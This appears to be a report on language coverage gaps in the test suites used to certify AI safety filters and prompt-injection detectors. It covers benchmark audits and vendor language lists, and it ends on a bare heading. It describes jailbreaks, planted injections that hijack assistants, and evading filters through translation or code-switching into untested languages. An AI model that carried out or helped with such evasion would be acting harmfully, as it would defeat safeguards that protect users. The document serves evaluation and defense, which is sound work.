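# Language coverage gaps in the test suites used to certify AI safety defenses

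## How a defense can pass a test that leaves most languages out

Companies that build AI models equip them with defenses against misuse. To show that a defense works, they run it through a test suite, a fixed set of inputs with rules for grading what comes out. Many test suites are wholly or mostly in English, the language that also dominates safety research. The models themselves read and write dozens of languages. A defense can therefore earn a high score although nobody has ever tried it in Bengali or Yoruba, which some of its users speak and which an attacker can reach through a translation service. Such a language is an untested language: people use the defense in it, or can attack the defense in it, and the suite never tries it. ("Language" means a human language here, unless the text says otherwise.)

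### Defenses and the attacks on them

A defense is anything meant to stop harmful output or hijacked behavior. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to turn down harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model helps anyway, for instance by asking for the recipe as a scene in a spy novel. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the system's own user.

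A safety filter, also known as a guardrail or guard model, is a separate model or service that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. If someone asks for help forging a prescription, the filter can stop the request before the main model reads it. The filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, labels each incoming request safe or unsafe, names the kind of risk, and leaves the application to block the request, log it or pass it to a person.

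Injection detectors deal with a different attacker, one who plants instructions in material that a model will read, to make it act against its user's wishes. (NIST's definition of prompt injection also covers instructions that a user types in directly, but here the term means only the planted kind.) In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an assistant to research apartments, and one listing contains text meant to make the assistant recommend it whatever the user wanted. In a worse case, an email gets an assistant with access to the inbox to send the attacker the user's bank statements. A detector such as the one in Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* scans prompts and documents for attacks before the model generates anything.

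Products often combine several of these defenses, which makes it harder to tell which one failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that safety can degrade outside English and that it is still unclear whether the cause is the model, the filters around it or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

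### What a test suite measures

Suppose a tester gives a filter 100 attacks and 100 harmless messages. The filter stops 90 of the attacks but also flags 30 of the harmless messages.

- The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get the harmful result, here 10%. (For a filter on its own, slipping past it counts as success, even if the model behind it would have refused.)
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the defense wrongly blocks or flags, here 30%.
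- F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many attacks the filter catches (90%) with how many of its alarms are right (90 out of 120, or 75%). The formula is 2 × 90 × 75 / (90 + 75), which gives about 82.

The attack success rate can be badly misleading on its own, since a filter that flagged every message would reduce it to zero. An early HaloGuard design was trained on translated harmful requests without translated harmless ones to balance them, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. That design would have scored very well on a test suite with many Chinese attacks and no harmless Chinese messages.

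Someone also has to decide which answers are harmful. When there are thousands of answers, testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combined model judges with human checks and defined the attack success rate as unsafe responses divided by all responses. They noticed that this measure was flawed because one DeepSeek model, which reads images as well as text, often answered attacks with meaningless strings of characters, and the judge counted those as safe. A model that barely understands a language could look safe in that language for the same reason.

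### What a pass is worth

Here, certifying a defense means, broadly, presenting a test result as a reason to trust it. Sometimes this involves a formal certificate. One example is AIUC-1, which covers AI agents (systems that take actions for a user) and combines adversarial testing with an audit of the organization, carried out by BSI, the British standards body. More often, the certification is a grade on a public benchmark, a sentence in a vendor's documentation, or a table in a system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model.

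A software conformance test checks whether an implementation does what its specification requires. *Conformance Testing*, by Gray, Goldfine and colleagues, describes how testers feed in valid and invalid inputs and compare the outputs with the expected results. An error shows that the implementation does not conform, but the absence of errors does not prove that it does. Confidence grows as the inputs become more numerous and more varied. Adding another thousand English attacks to a test suite makes it larger but does not increase the variety of languages.

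AI defenses call for extra caution because a filter learns its behavior from examples, and what it learned from English examples may not carry over to Thai. In early trials, HaloGuard's developers found that their filter missed translated harmful requests much more often than English ones. *SafeDialBench* (2025) concluded from its Chinese and English tests that safety "cannot be reliably generalized across languages". AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns customers that the guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". English results may predict results in some other languages, but showing this takes separate evidence.

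### A thousand attacks, fifty of them not in English

Adding other languages to a suite does not fix the problem if each has too few items. In an invented suite of 1,000 attacks, with 950 in English, 10 in each of five other languages, and a pass mark of 90%, a defense could pass by blocking 900 of the English attacks and none of the others.

| | Attacks | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
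| English | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Five other languages | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Whole suite | 1,000 | 941 | 94.1% |

The filter passes comfortably, even though four out of five attacks in the five languages other than English get through. It would have scored 98% on an English-only suite, so including those languages lowered its score by less than four points.

A filter can pass a mostly English test suite even if it misses every attack in other languages. If 950 of a suite's 1,000 attacks are in English and the pass mark is 90%, a filter that catches 98% of the English attacks scores 93.1% even if it misses all fifty attacks in the other five languages. In general, the score is *we* + (1 − *w*)*o*, where *w* is the English share of the suite, *e* is the share of English attacks caught and *o* is the share caught in the other languages. When *e* is 98% and *o* is zero, the filter passes as long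 as English makes up about 92% or more of the suite. If each of the six languages counted equally, a filter that caught 98% of attacks in English and 20% in the other languages would score 33%.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, is a real scheme that comes close to this. Its reference method draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The bank must "fully cover" each language that the service supports, so a provider can't omit one altogether. But the standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, 50 for some and 20 for others, and none for each language. A provider could put 1,900 Chinese questions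 and 100 English ones in the bank and satisfy every numerical rule. A draw of 1,000 would then contain about 50 English questions, and a model that failed all of them could still score 95%. Because the standard gives no number for full coverage, an assessor would have to judge whether 100 questions are enough.

The 20% catch rate in the invented example is deliberately low. Measured gaps between English and other languages vary widely by model, and in the joint international testing reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), safeguards in other languages tended to lag only slightly behind English. But a buyer can't easily tell from the combined score whether a filter's gap is large or small. If the filter in the example had caught 90% of the non-English attacks instead of 20%, its score would have risen only from 94.1% to 97.6%.

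### Four things a single score can hide

Someone who reads "94.1%" and wants to know about Swahili has no way to tell these cases apart:

1. The suite contains no Swahili, so the language is not tested.
2. The suite contains some Swahili, but too few items to settle anything.
3. The testers ran plenty of Swahili items and did not report the result separately.
4. The defense was bad at Swahili, and the average absorbed the failure.

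W3C, the web's standards body, ran into a similar problem. Its *Test Development FAQ* (2005) recommends a set of outcomes that includes "notTested" and "cannotTell" alongside "pass" and "fail", which covers three of the four cases. The remaining case, the third, depends on what the testers publish, and W3C advises them to issue a coverage report with the suite. Its draft guidelines, *TestGL 20040404* (2004), give the reason: "Users need to know what is covered and what is not."

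W3C also distinguishes breadth of coverage (how many features have at least one test) from depth (how thoroughly the tests exercise each feature). The thousand-attack suite has some breadth, since its makers could truthfully advertise it as covering six languages, but it has almost no depth in five of them. Ten attacks are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely. A filter that catches only 80% of Swahili attacks overall will catch all ten about one time in nine, and a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. The 950 English attacks, by contrast, are enough to estimate the English rate to within about one percentage point.

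A low score in one language also needs careful interpretation, because it may come from the test items rather than the language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, point out that overall attack success rates often mix up the effects of the prompts, the model, the attacker's budget and the language. A clumsy translation can weaken an attack or turn it into a different request. Some test writers prefer transcreation, rewriting an item for another language and culture to preserve its point.

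More testing helps with the first two cases, publication helps with the third, and a real failure requires repairing the defense. The Frontier Model Forum advises breaking results down by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by type of harm, rather than reporting a single aggregate score.

### Why English speakers should care as well

Language parity means that a defense protects users about equally well, and blocks harmless text about equally rarely, in every language its maker says it covers. Without parity, speakers of the neglected languages are the first to be harmed. They get harmful answers more often, and a filter like HaloGuard's early design may also block their harmless messages, such as remarks about the weather. Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, called it the "unintentional" scenario when an ordinary user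 writes in their own language and gets an unsafe answer without trying to.

Their "intentional" scenario affects everyone else. An attacker does not have to write in their own language or the victim's. Deng and colleagues noted that an attacker could find malicious instructions online and run them through a translation service. Against the filter in the example, an attack in English succeeds about once in fifty tries, while the same attack in one of the other five languages succeeds four times in five. The score of 94.1% applies to an attacker who picks a language at random in the same proportions as the suite, and I can think of no reason a real attacker would do that.

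In a prompt injection attack, the attacker and the victim don't need to share a language. Someone who reads and writes only English may send an assistant to a web page with a hidden instruction in Korean, and the detector must then be able to catch the attack in Korean. Attackers can also mix languages in one text, as many bilingual people do every day. In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists this practice, called code-switching, among the known ways to defeat filters trained mostly on text in one language. The Forum also argues that tests against deliberate attacks should cover more languages than ordinary usage would justify, since an attacker can exploit a language that hardly any customer speaks.

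### The missing language can be a very large one

This problem can affect languages with plenty of training text as well as low-resource languages, which have little, however many people speak them. Low-resource languages seem to be badly served. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of safety filters in African languages, every family of models scored highest on the English baseline. But Chinese has an enormous amount of training text, and in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2025), a study of jailbreaks against closed commercial models, every model tested was jailbroken more often in Chinese than in English.

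A suite written only in Chinese can also miss failures that appear in English. Ying and colleagues built 3,100 test questions from Chinese regulatory requirements, in both Chinese and English, and used them to test two DeepSeek models. In the four categories they could grade, attack success rates for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were between 15% and 28% in Chinese and between 54% and 69% in English. The averages were about 22% and 62%, so a Chinese-only test would have missed most of the problem. The gap for DeepSeek-V3 was only about four percentage points, and V3 did slightly worse in Chinese on commercial misconduct.

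## Counts of languages in safety papers and benchmarks

Two audits had inclusion criteria broad enough to measure how common English-only work is. They found that English is the only language used in nearly four in five safety papers and nearly four in five open safety datasets. Later reviews excluded all or nearly all English-only work, so they are more useful for measuring how thin coverage is in tests that include other languages.

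### Papers, 2020 to 2024

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, went through the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for computing with human language. They pulled out nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and noted the topic and languages of each. About 28% had nothing to do with the safety of language models, so they dropped those. The rest divide like this (the shares are worked out from their yearly counts):

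| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 6 | 8 | 11 | 26 | 118 |
| Another language, or several | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| English-only share | 86% | 73% | 85% | 76% | 77% |

Over the five years from 2020 to 2024, 169 of 218 papers (78%) were English-only. The gap that Yong and colleagues describe as growing widened from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the English-only share stayed roughly the same as safety research at these venues grew about twentyfold.

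English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. A shortage of text can't explain the gap, since Chinese text is plentiful. Most papers that cover Chinese, Arabic or Spanish do so alongside other languages, and Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. A paper that broad has little room to analyze failures in any one language. The imbalance is greatest in research on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on jailbreaks, the topics most closely related to the defenses discussed in this report.

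Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mention the word "English", so Yong and colleagues had to look up the underlying datasets to classify them. Every paper on other languages named its languages. If the 50.6% applies to all 169 English-only papers, about 85 of them don't name the language they studied, which is nearly two in five of all the safety papers in the survey. If such a paper reports that a defense stops 95% of attacks, someone who repeats the figure in a product document has seen no wording that limits the claim to English.

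The count of papers that name their languages looks reliable. Annotators who classified the same papers independently had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.80 on this question, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of papers is easier to question because the keyword rule could miss non-English work. For example, a paper on hate speech in Hindi may never use the word "safety". On the other hand, Yong and colleagues picked ACL venues because they believe them to be more linguistically diverse than the big machine-learning conferences, where the English share may well be higher. Their topic categories don't include prompt injection, so the survey gives no separate figure for injection detectors.

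### Open datasets, 2018 to 2024

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, counted datasets instead of papers. They found 144 freely downloadable text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, released between June 2018 and December 17, 2024. They avoided keyword searches because many relevant datasets never mention safety. Instead, they published a list of 44 datasets they already knew, added 51 that researchers suggested on Twitter and Reddit, and found another 49 through the references in the accompanying publications.

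Of these 144, 113 (78.5%) are in English only. Ten are in Chinese only, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The other 16 combine English with at least one more language, so English is in 129 overall.

The two methods are very different but give almost the same share, which is reassuring. They are not fully independent, though, because 68 of the 144 datasets were published at ACL venues. An appeal on Twitter and Reddit also probably reaches fewer dataset builders in China or Korea than in the United States.

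One of the 144 covers 106 languages by automatic translation from English, while the other 143 together cover 31. The total for all 144 therefore makes the field's language coverage look much broader than it is.

*SafetyPrompts* is out of date because its cutoff is two years old and new datasets appear quickly. Of the 144 datasets it covers, 59 date from 2024 alone. None of the later reviews below repeats the count on the same terms, so they don't show whether the English-only share has since fallen.

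### Benchmarks that go beyond English

In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) examined 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 27 test safety in a broad sense that includes hate speech and content moderation, and ten test general ability and serve as a comparison. To be included, a benchmark had to focus on safety, cover languages other than English, or be an English-only benchmark that multilingual work borrows from. Only two are English-only.

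Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 7 focus on low-resource languages. "Multilingual" often means French, German and Spanish. Bengali usually counts as low-resource despite its roughly 230 million native speakers. Mustafa and Wu distinguish a shortage of text from what they call evaluation scarcity, where a language can have a fair amount of text and still have no safety test. They find that the languages of Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and the languages of much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent from current safety testing.

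Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because Mustafa and Wu chose the ten as examples of method, not as a sample of the field. The ten do show that researchers already know how to collect test material in African and Indian languages.

Mustafa and Wu then scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions, two of which don't apply to the ability benchmarks. The dimensions include the source of the text (most benchmarks rely at least partly on translation), whether the categories of harm fit the place, and how results are reported. Three of the dimensions directly concern untested languages.

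**Dialect and code-switching.** A benchmark scores 0 if it uses only the standard written variety, 1 for partial coverage and 2 if it varies dialect or language mixing systematically. Eighteen of the 27 scored 0, and the average of 0.44 is the lowest of the nine averages. Of the three that scored 2, two come from Singapore, where everyday Singlish can mix English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil in one sentence, and the third uses code-switching as a jailbreak. A benchmark that lists Arabic may therefore contain only formal written Arabic and omit the dialects people type to a chatbot in Cairo or Casablanca.

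Seven of the 27 benchmarks scored 0 on false positives because they neither measure nor discuss them. Another 15 scored 1 because they touch on the problem but have no measure based on harmless inputs. Only five scored 2. By these scores, 22 benchmarks have no direct way to detect a filter that blocks nearly everything in Bengali, whether harmful or harmless.

Of the 19 safety benchmarks that cover more than one language, 18 got full marks for reporting results by language and the other got 1. Seven benchmarks got 0 for reporting only an aggregate score, but all seven cover a single language. Reporting is therefore better than Mustafa and Wu's summary suggests when it lists aggregate scores among the field's recurring faults. If a buyer sees only an average for a multilingual benchmark, whoever quoted the benchmark probably left out the breakdown.

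Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu rescored 12 of them without seeing Mustafa's scores. Across 98 pairs of scores, the two matched exactly 51% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. Two people picking scores at random on a three-point scale would match exactly 33% of the time and come within one point 78% of the time, so the 92% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement, was 0.43. This is moderate agreement, well below what Yong and colleagues reported for their simpler yes-or-no questions.

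Agreement was highest on local categories of harm (0.71) and among the lowest on dialect and code-switching (0.21), the dimension that produced the figure of 18 out of 27. Mustafa and Wu rechecked the 48 disagreements against the source papers and changed the original score in 18 of them. They also sharpened the weakest definitions and applied them to all 37 benchmarks, but they report no agreement figure for the new versions. In unclear cases Mustafa chose the lower score, which would add zeros. Wu worked from prepared summaries of the papers, so the recheck could not catch evidence that a summary had left out.

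It would therefore be unwise to rank a benchmark with a total of 14 above one with 12. The claim that most safety benchmarks ignore dialect is safer, because at least five of the 18 zeros would have to be wrong for it to be false. That error rate is higher than the average found in the recheck, but it is possible for dialect.

A broader review supports the same conclusion. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, which appeared at the ACL's European conference in March 2026, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues analyzed 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025. They searched Google Scholar in May 2025, stopped when two consecutive pages of results brought nothing new, and added papers from other sources, including the references in *SafetyPrompts*.

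Krasnodębska and colleagues found 111 languages, but one dataset alone covers 107. It is very probably the same automatically translated set that raised the total in *SafetyPrompts*. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. The researchers also sorted the languages into six classes by how much digital material exists for them. At least one language from the richest class appears in 89.7% of the datasets, and at least one from the poorest class in 7.7%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 39 datasets, in which case 7.7% would be three datasets.

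Only 30% of the datasets in this review are clearly described as containing adversarial examples, meaning inputs crafted to get around a defense. Many of the others may contain only plain harmful requests. A defense could therefore be tested in Italian on several of these datasets without being tested on any Italian jailbreaks.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, out of more than 7,000 spoken worldwide. In the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, the most common number of languages was one, followed by about eight or ten.

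### African languages

Africa has over 2,000 languages, but very few safety tests exist for them. For the August 2026 review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues searched three research databases with terms that included Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic. They excluded work that covered only English and cut about 1,500 records to 50 studies, using an AI model for one round of the screening. They name three benchmarks for African languages: UbuntuGuard, Uhura, which mostly concerns truthfulness, and one that measures how refusals weaken in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Their list for South and Southeast Asia is much longer. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreaks for African languages, came out in June, and its makers knew of no earlier hand-curated jailbreak benchmark for these languages.

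The number three depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Mustafa and Wu include AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items for detecting hate speech in 15 African languages, but Lemofouet and colleagues leave it out. Both choices are defensible, since AfriHate tests whether software recognizes hateful posts, not whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Still, only a reader of Mustafa and Wu's review would conclude that 15 African languages have a safety benchmark.

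For some languages, a shortage of text alone can no longer explain the shortage of tests. Masakhane, a research community for African languages, assessed which of them could join a safety benchmark now. Its *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), published in October, rates 15 languages as "fully ready", including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu. It rates another 10 as "mostly ready" and 33 as "emerging". The rest need foundational support.

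The ratings are based on the amount of web text, the quality of machine translation into the language, the number of speakers, and whether a country where people speak it has a national AI policy. They therefore measure whether someone could build a test, not how many tests exist. Translation quality makes sense to include because developers often make a safety test by translating an English one. The policy criterion is harder to defend. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries have such a policy, and having one is better evidence of whether a government might ask for a test than of whether anyone can write it.

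The lowest category is also somewhat circular. Azime and colleagues put every language there that is missing from FLORES-200, a standard set of texts for testing translation, except Nigerian Pidgin. A language can therefore rank as unready for one benchmark because it is missing from another. The top of the list is still useful to anyone who commissions a test suite, since a vendor with customers in Nigeria could not reasonably say that Hausa or Yoruba is too obscure to test.

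### Why the counts differ, and what they miss

The rule for letting work in can decide the answer before anyone starts counting. Here is the English-only share in each audit:

| Audit | What it counted | Period | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | Safety papers at ACL venues | 2020–2024 | 78% |
| Röttger and colleagues | Open safety datasets | 2018–2024 | 78.5% |
| Mustafa and Wu | Safety benchmarks, chosen mainly for reach beyond English | 2019–2026 | 7% (2 of 27) |
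| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Safety studies beyond English | 2021–2025 | None, by rule |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | Safety studies on low-resource and multilingual settings | 2021–2026 | None, by rule |

The last column is not evidence that English-only testing has died out. Inclusion rules can also be unclear within a single review. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that they omitted papers on only one language, yet the largest group in their count is the ten single-language datasets.

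Language counts also depend on what is treated as one language. Krasnodębska and colleagues merge regional varieties, partly because many papers don't specify which one they used. Azime and colleagues list Egyptian, Tunisian and Moroccan Arabic separately, and list Kanuri and Tamasheq twice each because people write them in two scripts. A benchmark in Modern Standard Arabic therefore covers Arabic under the first rule, but would leave all three of those varieties untested under the second.

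Language counts can also overstate coverage. AfriHate is large, but some of its languages have fewer than 200 examples of hate speech. AraSafe, a set of 12,000 prompts from Arabic speakers in eight countries, drew about two-thirds of its contributors from Egypt. DuoGuard, a safety filter, builds on a model that supports 29 languages, but its developers evaluated the filter in four.

The largest gap lies between published research and the tests that companies run. Röttger and colleagues examined the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Thirteen releases reported no safety results. Of the 16 that reported some, 11 used undisclosed private test data. Together, the 29 releases used only 14 open datasets. Most of the 144 datasets behind the 78.5% figure therefore had no visible use in these releases. Outsiders had no way to find out whether the private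 tests covered many more languages or only English.

Yong and colleagues made a similar check on 24 leading models whose developers had published a report. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and attack testing in more than one language. (Some of the other developers may have done such work without reporting it.)

Safety testers often have no list of languages to cover, because developers do not routinely state which languages a model supports, as Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*. A stated list would not be enough to decide which languages to test, because people also use models in languages the developer never claimed to support. The paper gives the example of the French company Mistral, which claimed support for only a handful of languages,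 although multilingual users relied on its models more than on some that researchers had built to be multilingual.

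## Languages covered by the tests and documents that vouch for defenses

Buyers who can't see a company's private tests have to rely on public benchmarks and on what the company has written about its defense. Either can leave languages out, and it matters a lot whether the gap is disclosed or silent. A gap is disclosed if the tester names the languages tested, because a buyer in Dhaka can then see that Bengali is missing. It is silent if the tester publishes a score without naming any language.

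### Injection benchmarks

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its new prompt injection benchmark with nine earlier ones, including whether each has multilingual cases. According to the comparison, NotInject and BrowseSafe, the benchmark that BrowseSafe++ extends, have them. BIPIA, InjecAgent, AgentDojo, ASB, WASP, WAInjectBench and DTap-Bench do not.

Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, an AI search company, and the comparison is meant to show what their own benchmark adds, so they had some reason to be strict with the others. Even a single Spanish example could earn a benchmark a tick in the column. NotInject comes from work on overdefense, the tendency of filters to flag harmless text, so it mainly measures false alarms. That leaves BrowseSafe as the only one of the nine that Chen and colleagues describe as covering multilingual attacks.

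BrowseSafe++ has "languages" in its title and records the language of every injection, most of which come from real websites. Its test portion contains 9,175 attacks:

| Language of the injection | Attacks in the test portion |
|---|---|
| English | 8,350 |
| Spanish | 314 |
| French | 158 |
| Portuguese | 147 |
| Russian | 123 |
| German | 92 |
| Chinese | 73 |
| Italian | 43 |
| Polish | 27 |
| 25 other languages | 1 to 18 each |
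| Bengali, Swahili, Tamil, Telugu | 0 |

An injection that mixes languages counts under each of them. The 314 Spanish attacks are enough to estimate a catch rate to within about three or four percentage points, but the four Hindi attacks are too few for a useful estimate.

A detector that caught every injection containing some English, missed all the rest and never raised a false alarm would catch 91% of the attacks and have an F1 of about 95. It would beat GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model in the main comparison, which has an F1 of 91.55. The main results would not reveal the detector's failure in other languages because they are broken down by page format, such as HTML or a screenshot. But each injection has a language label, so anyone with the data could calculate results by language for the larger languages.

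*INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of injections against AI agents, is narrower and more open about it. A limitations paragraph headed "English-only" states that all the tasks, attacks and judge prompts are in English and that the developers have not measured robustness across languages. Because the judge prompts are also in English, a tester who wanted to extend the benchmark to Thai would have to check that the model judge grades Thai answers correctly, as well as translate the 56 attacks. The paragraph is in an appendix, where a careful buyer can find it, but someone who only sees a ranking of models will probably miss it.

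When a vendor quotes a benchmark, the buyer may not learn which languages it covers. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check for signs of hijacking in an AI agent's actions. With the default model, at a setting that catches 95% of attacks, 99.86% of its alarms are right. The test used 1,046 samples from AgentDojo, one of the seven benchmarks with no multilingual cases, and 537 synthetic attacks that OpenAI made. OpenAI does not name the language of either set. The check may work well in languages other than English, since the models behind it read many of them, but customers cannot tell from the published results.

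The 99.86% is also less impressive than it looks. Only 97 of the 1,583 samples are harmless, so a check that flagged everything would be right 94% of the time. If OpenAI reported false alarms separately for ten languages, it would have fewer than ten harmless samples per language on average.

### Language lists from five vendors

Vendors usually disclose more about languages when they describe a filter than when they report a score. AWS and Microsoft list languages in their documentation. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* and Meta's model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* also list languages for those companies' filters. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) gives language information for its moderation model, which checks for harmful content rather than injections.

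| Filter | Languages tested | Where a buyer can find this |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | 84 entries, with some scripts listed separately | Page on language support |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Classic tier | English, French, Spanish | Same page |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish | "Limitations" in the documentation |
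| Google Cloud Model Armor | The same eight and Korean | Release note from June 2025 |
| Meta Llama Prompt Guard 2 | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | Model card |
| OpenAI moderation model | 40 languages | Launch announcement from September 2024 |

The AWS rows are for its filters against harmful content and prompt attacks. Microsoft, Google and Meta name eleven languages between them, which do not include Arabic, Russian, Bengali, Indonesian or any language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

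In these lists, "tested" means only that someone ran a test, so a filter that caught half of the attacks in Thai would still count as tested in Thai. The lists don't give catch rates or false-positive rates.

#### AWS

AWS names the most languages and defines its levels of support most clearly. A language is "optimized and supported" if AWS has tuned and tested the underlying models for it, and "supported" if AWS has only tested them. For prompt attacks, 17 of the 84 entries in the Standard tier are "optimized and supported", including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Vietnamese. Bengali, Russian, Swahili and Thai are among the other 67. AWS opens the page with its warning about unsupported languages and strongly recommends that customers test the languages they need.

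Language coverage in Bedrock Guardrails depends heavily on the tier. A German company might tell its users that the service screens their messages for attacks, but the Classic tier does not support German.

Each kind of filter also has its own list of languages. Customers can block "denied topics", subjects of their own choosing, in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo and Zulu, but none of the four is on the list for prompt attacks. A company that successfully tests its blocked topics in Hausa could wrongly conclude that the attack filter also works in Hausa. Yoruba is on neither list, although Azime and colleagues rated it fully ready for a safety benchmark. Hindi in Latin letters, which is how many people type it on a phone, is on the denied-topics list but not the prompt-attack list. The filter for specific words covers only English, French and Spanish.

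#### Microsoft

Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields in eight languages, which it lists as the first item under "Limitations" in the documentation. Microsoft says the feature can work in many others, though the quality might vary, and that customers should do their own testing "in all cases", which includes the eight.

Microsoft's product page lists the same eight languages for the wider family of content filters, in the frequently asked questions well below the product description. The list was the same in July 2025 and November 2026. Microsoft also says that custom categories, which customers train with examples of what they want to block, currently work well only in English. A customer in Tokyo might therefore have a custom filter that may barely work in Japanese, even though Microsoft has tested its attack filter in that language.

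#### Google

According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Model Armor handles other languages through a separate feature, multi-language detection. Customers have to enable it. The overview's list of limitations has entries on conversation history, encoded text, audio and video, but none on language.

Some customers can't enable the feature under the settings they need, because it depends on services that might process data in another country and they must keep their data in their own. According to Google Cloud's *Feature availability by region* in June 2026, the detectors for injections, jailbreaks and harmful content "support English only" in regions with limited support.

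By November that wording was gone. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* instead has a column for multi-language detection, which is marked "No" for seven regions that do have the injection filter, in Japan, India, Singapore, Australia, the UK, Canada and Brazil. The restriction applies to customers who require their data to stay in the country. Those who relax that requirement while the data is in transit or in use can get the missing features. A hospital in São Paulo that does not relax it gets an injection filter without multi-language detection, the feature meant for Portuguese.

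The table still shows the gap in those regions, but less clearly than before. Readers can't tell from it whether "No" means that the filter processes a Portuguese prompt poorly or not at all.

Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if it detected a different language from the one the application had declared, according to the Google Cloud release notes. If an application declared all its traffic to be English, a Korean attack would have gone through unscreened. Model Armor now evaluates every such request in the declared language, but a filter that treats Korean text as English may not be much better at catching the attack. A test suite that always declared the right language would have missed both problems.

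The list of nine tested languages may also be out of date. It comes from June 2025, and Google has since replaced the model behind the injection filter. According to the notes on version 3 (May 2026), it has fewer false positives and better detection. Google made version 4 available in September. Google doesn't name any languages in the notes for either version, so a customer who upgrades can't tell from them whether it repeated the tests in Korean.

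#### Meta

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two detectors that developers can download and run themselves. Meta trained the larger one on attacks in English and other languages. Meta suggests the smaller one for developers who have little computing power and are "focused only on English text".

That advice makes sense for jailbreaks if all users write in English and none is trying hard to break the defenses. It is risky for prompt injection, because the developer also has to consider the language of every page and document the assistant reads.

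The page with this advice does not name the other languages. The model card lists the eight languages in which Meta evaluated both detectors, but a developer who reads only the advice page learns just that the larger detector has some training outside English.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's current guide to its moderation models lists 13 categories of harmful content and shows which apply to images. It states that the main model does not classify audio and gives the maximum image file size, but it does not mention languages. The information in the 2024 announcement is still online, and OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* also refers to improved accuracy in forty languages, but a developer who reads only the guide would not know that OpenAI had tested any language other than English.

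In its announcement, OpenAI reports that the new model did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages, with a 6.4-fold improvement in Telugu and a 5.6-fold improvement in Bengali. If these multiples refer to the 0-to-1 score in the accompanying chart, the old model scored at most about 0.16 in Telugu, and a large part of the improvement comes from that low starting point. OpenAI also says the new model beats the old model's English score in ten languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Indonesian. That is a good result for those languages, but it does not show how far Telugu still lags behind English.

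OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the moderation model and warns developers in the guide that they may need to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores. The 2024 tests, like Google's list, therefore apply to a particular version.

### Scores with a language attached

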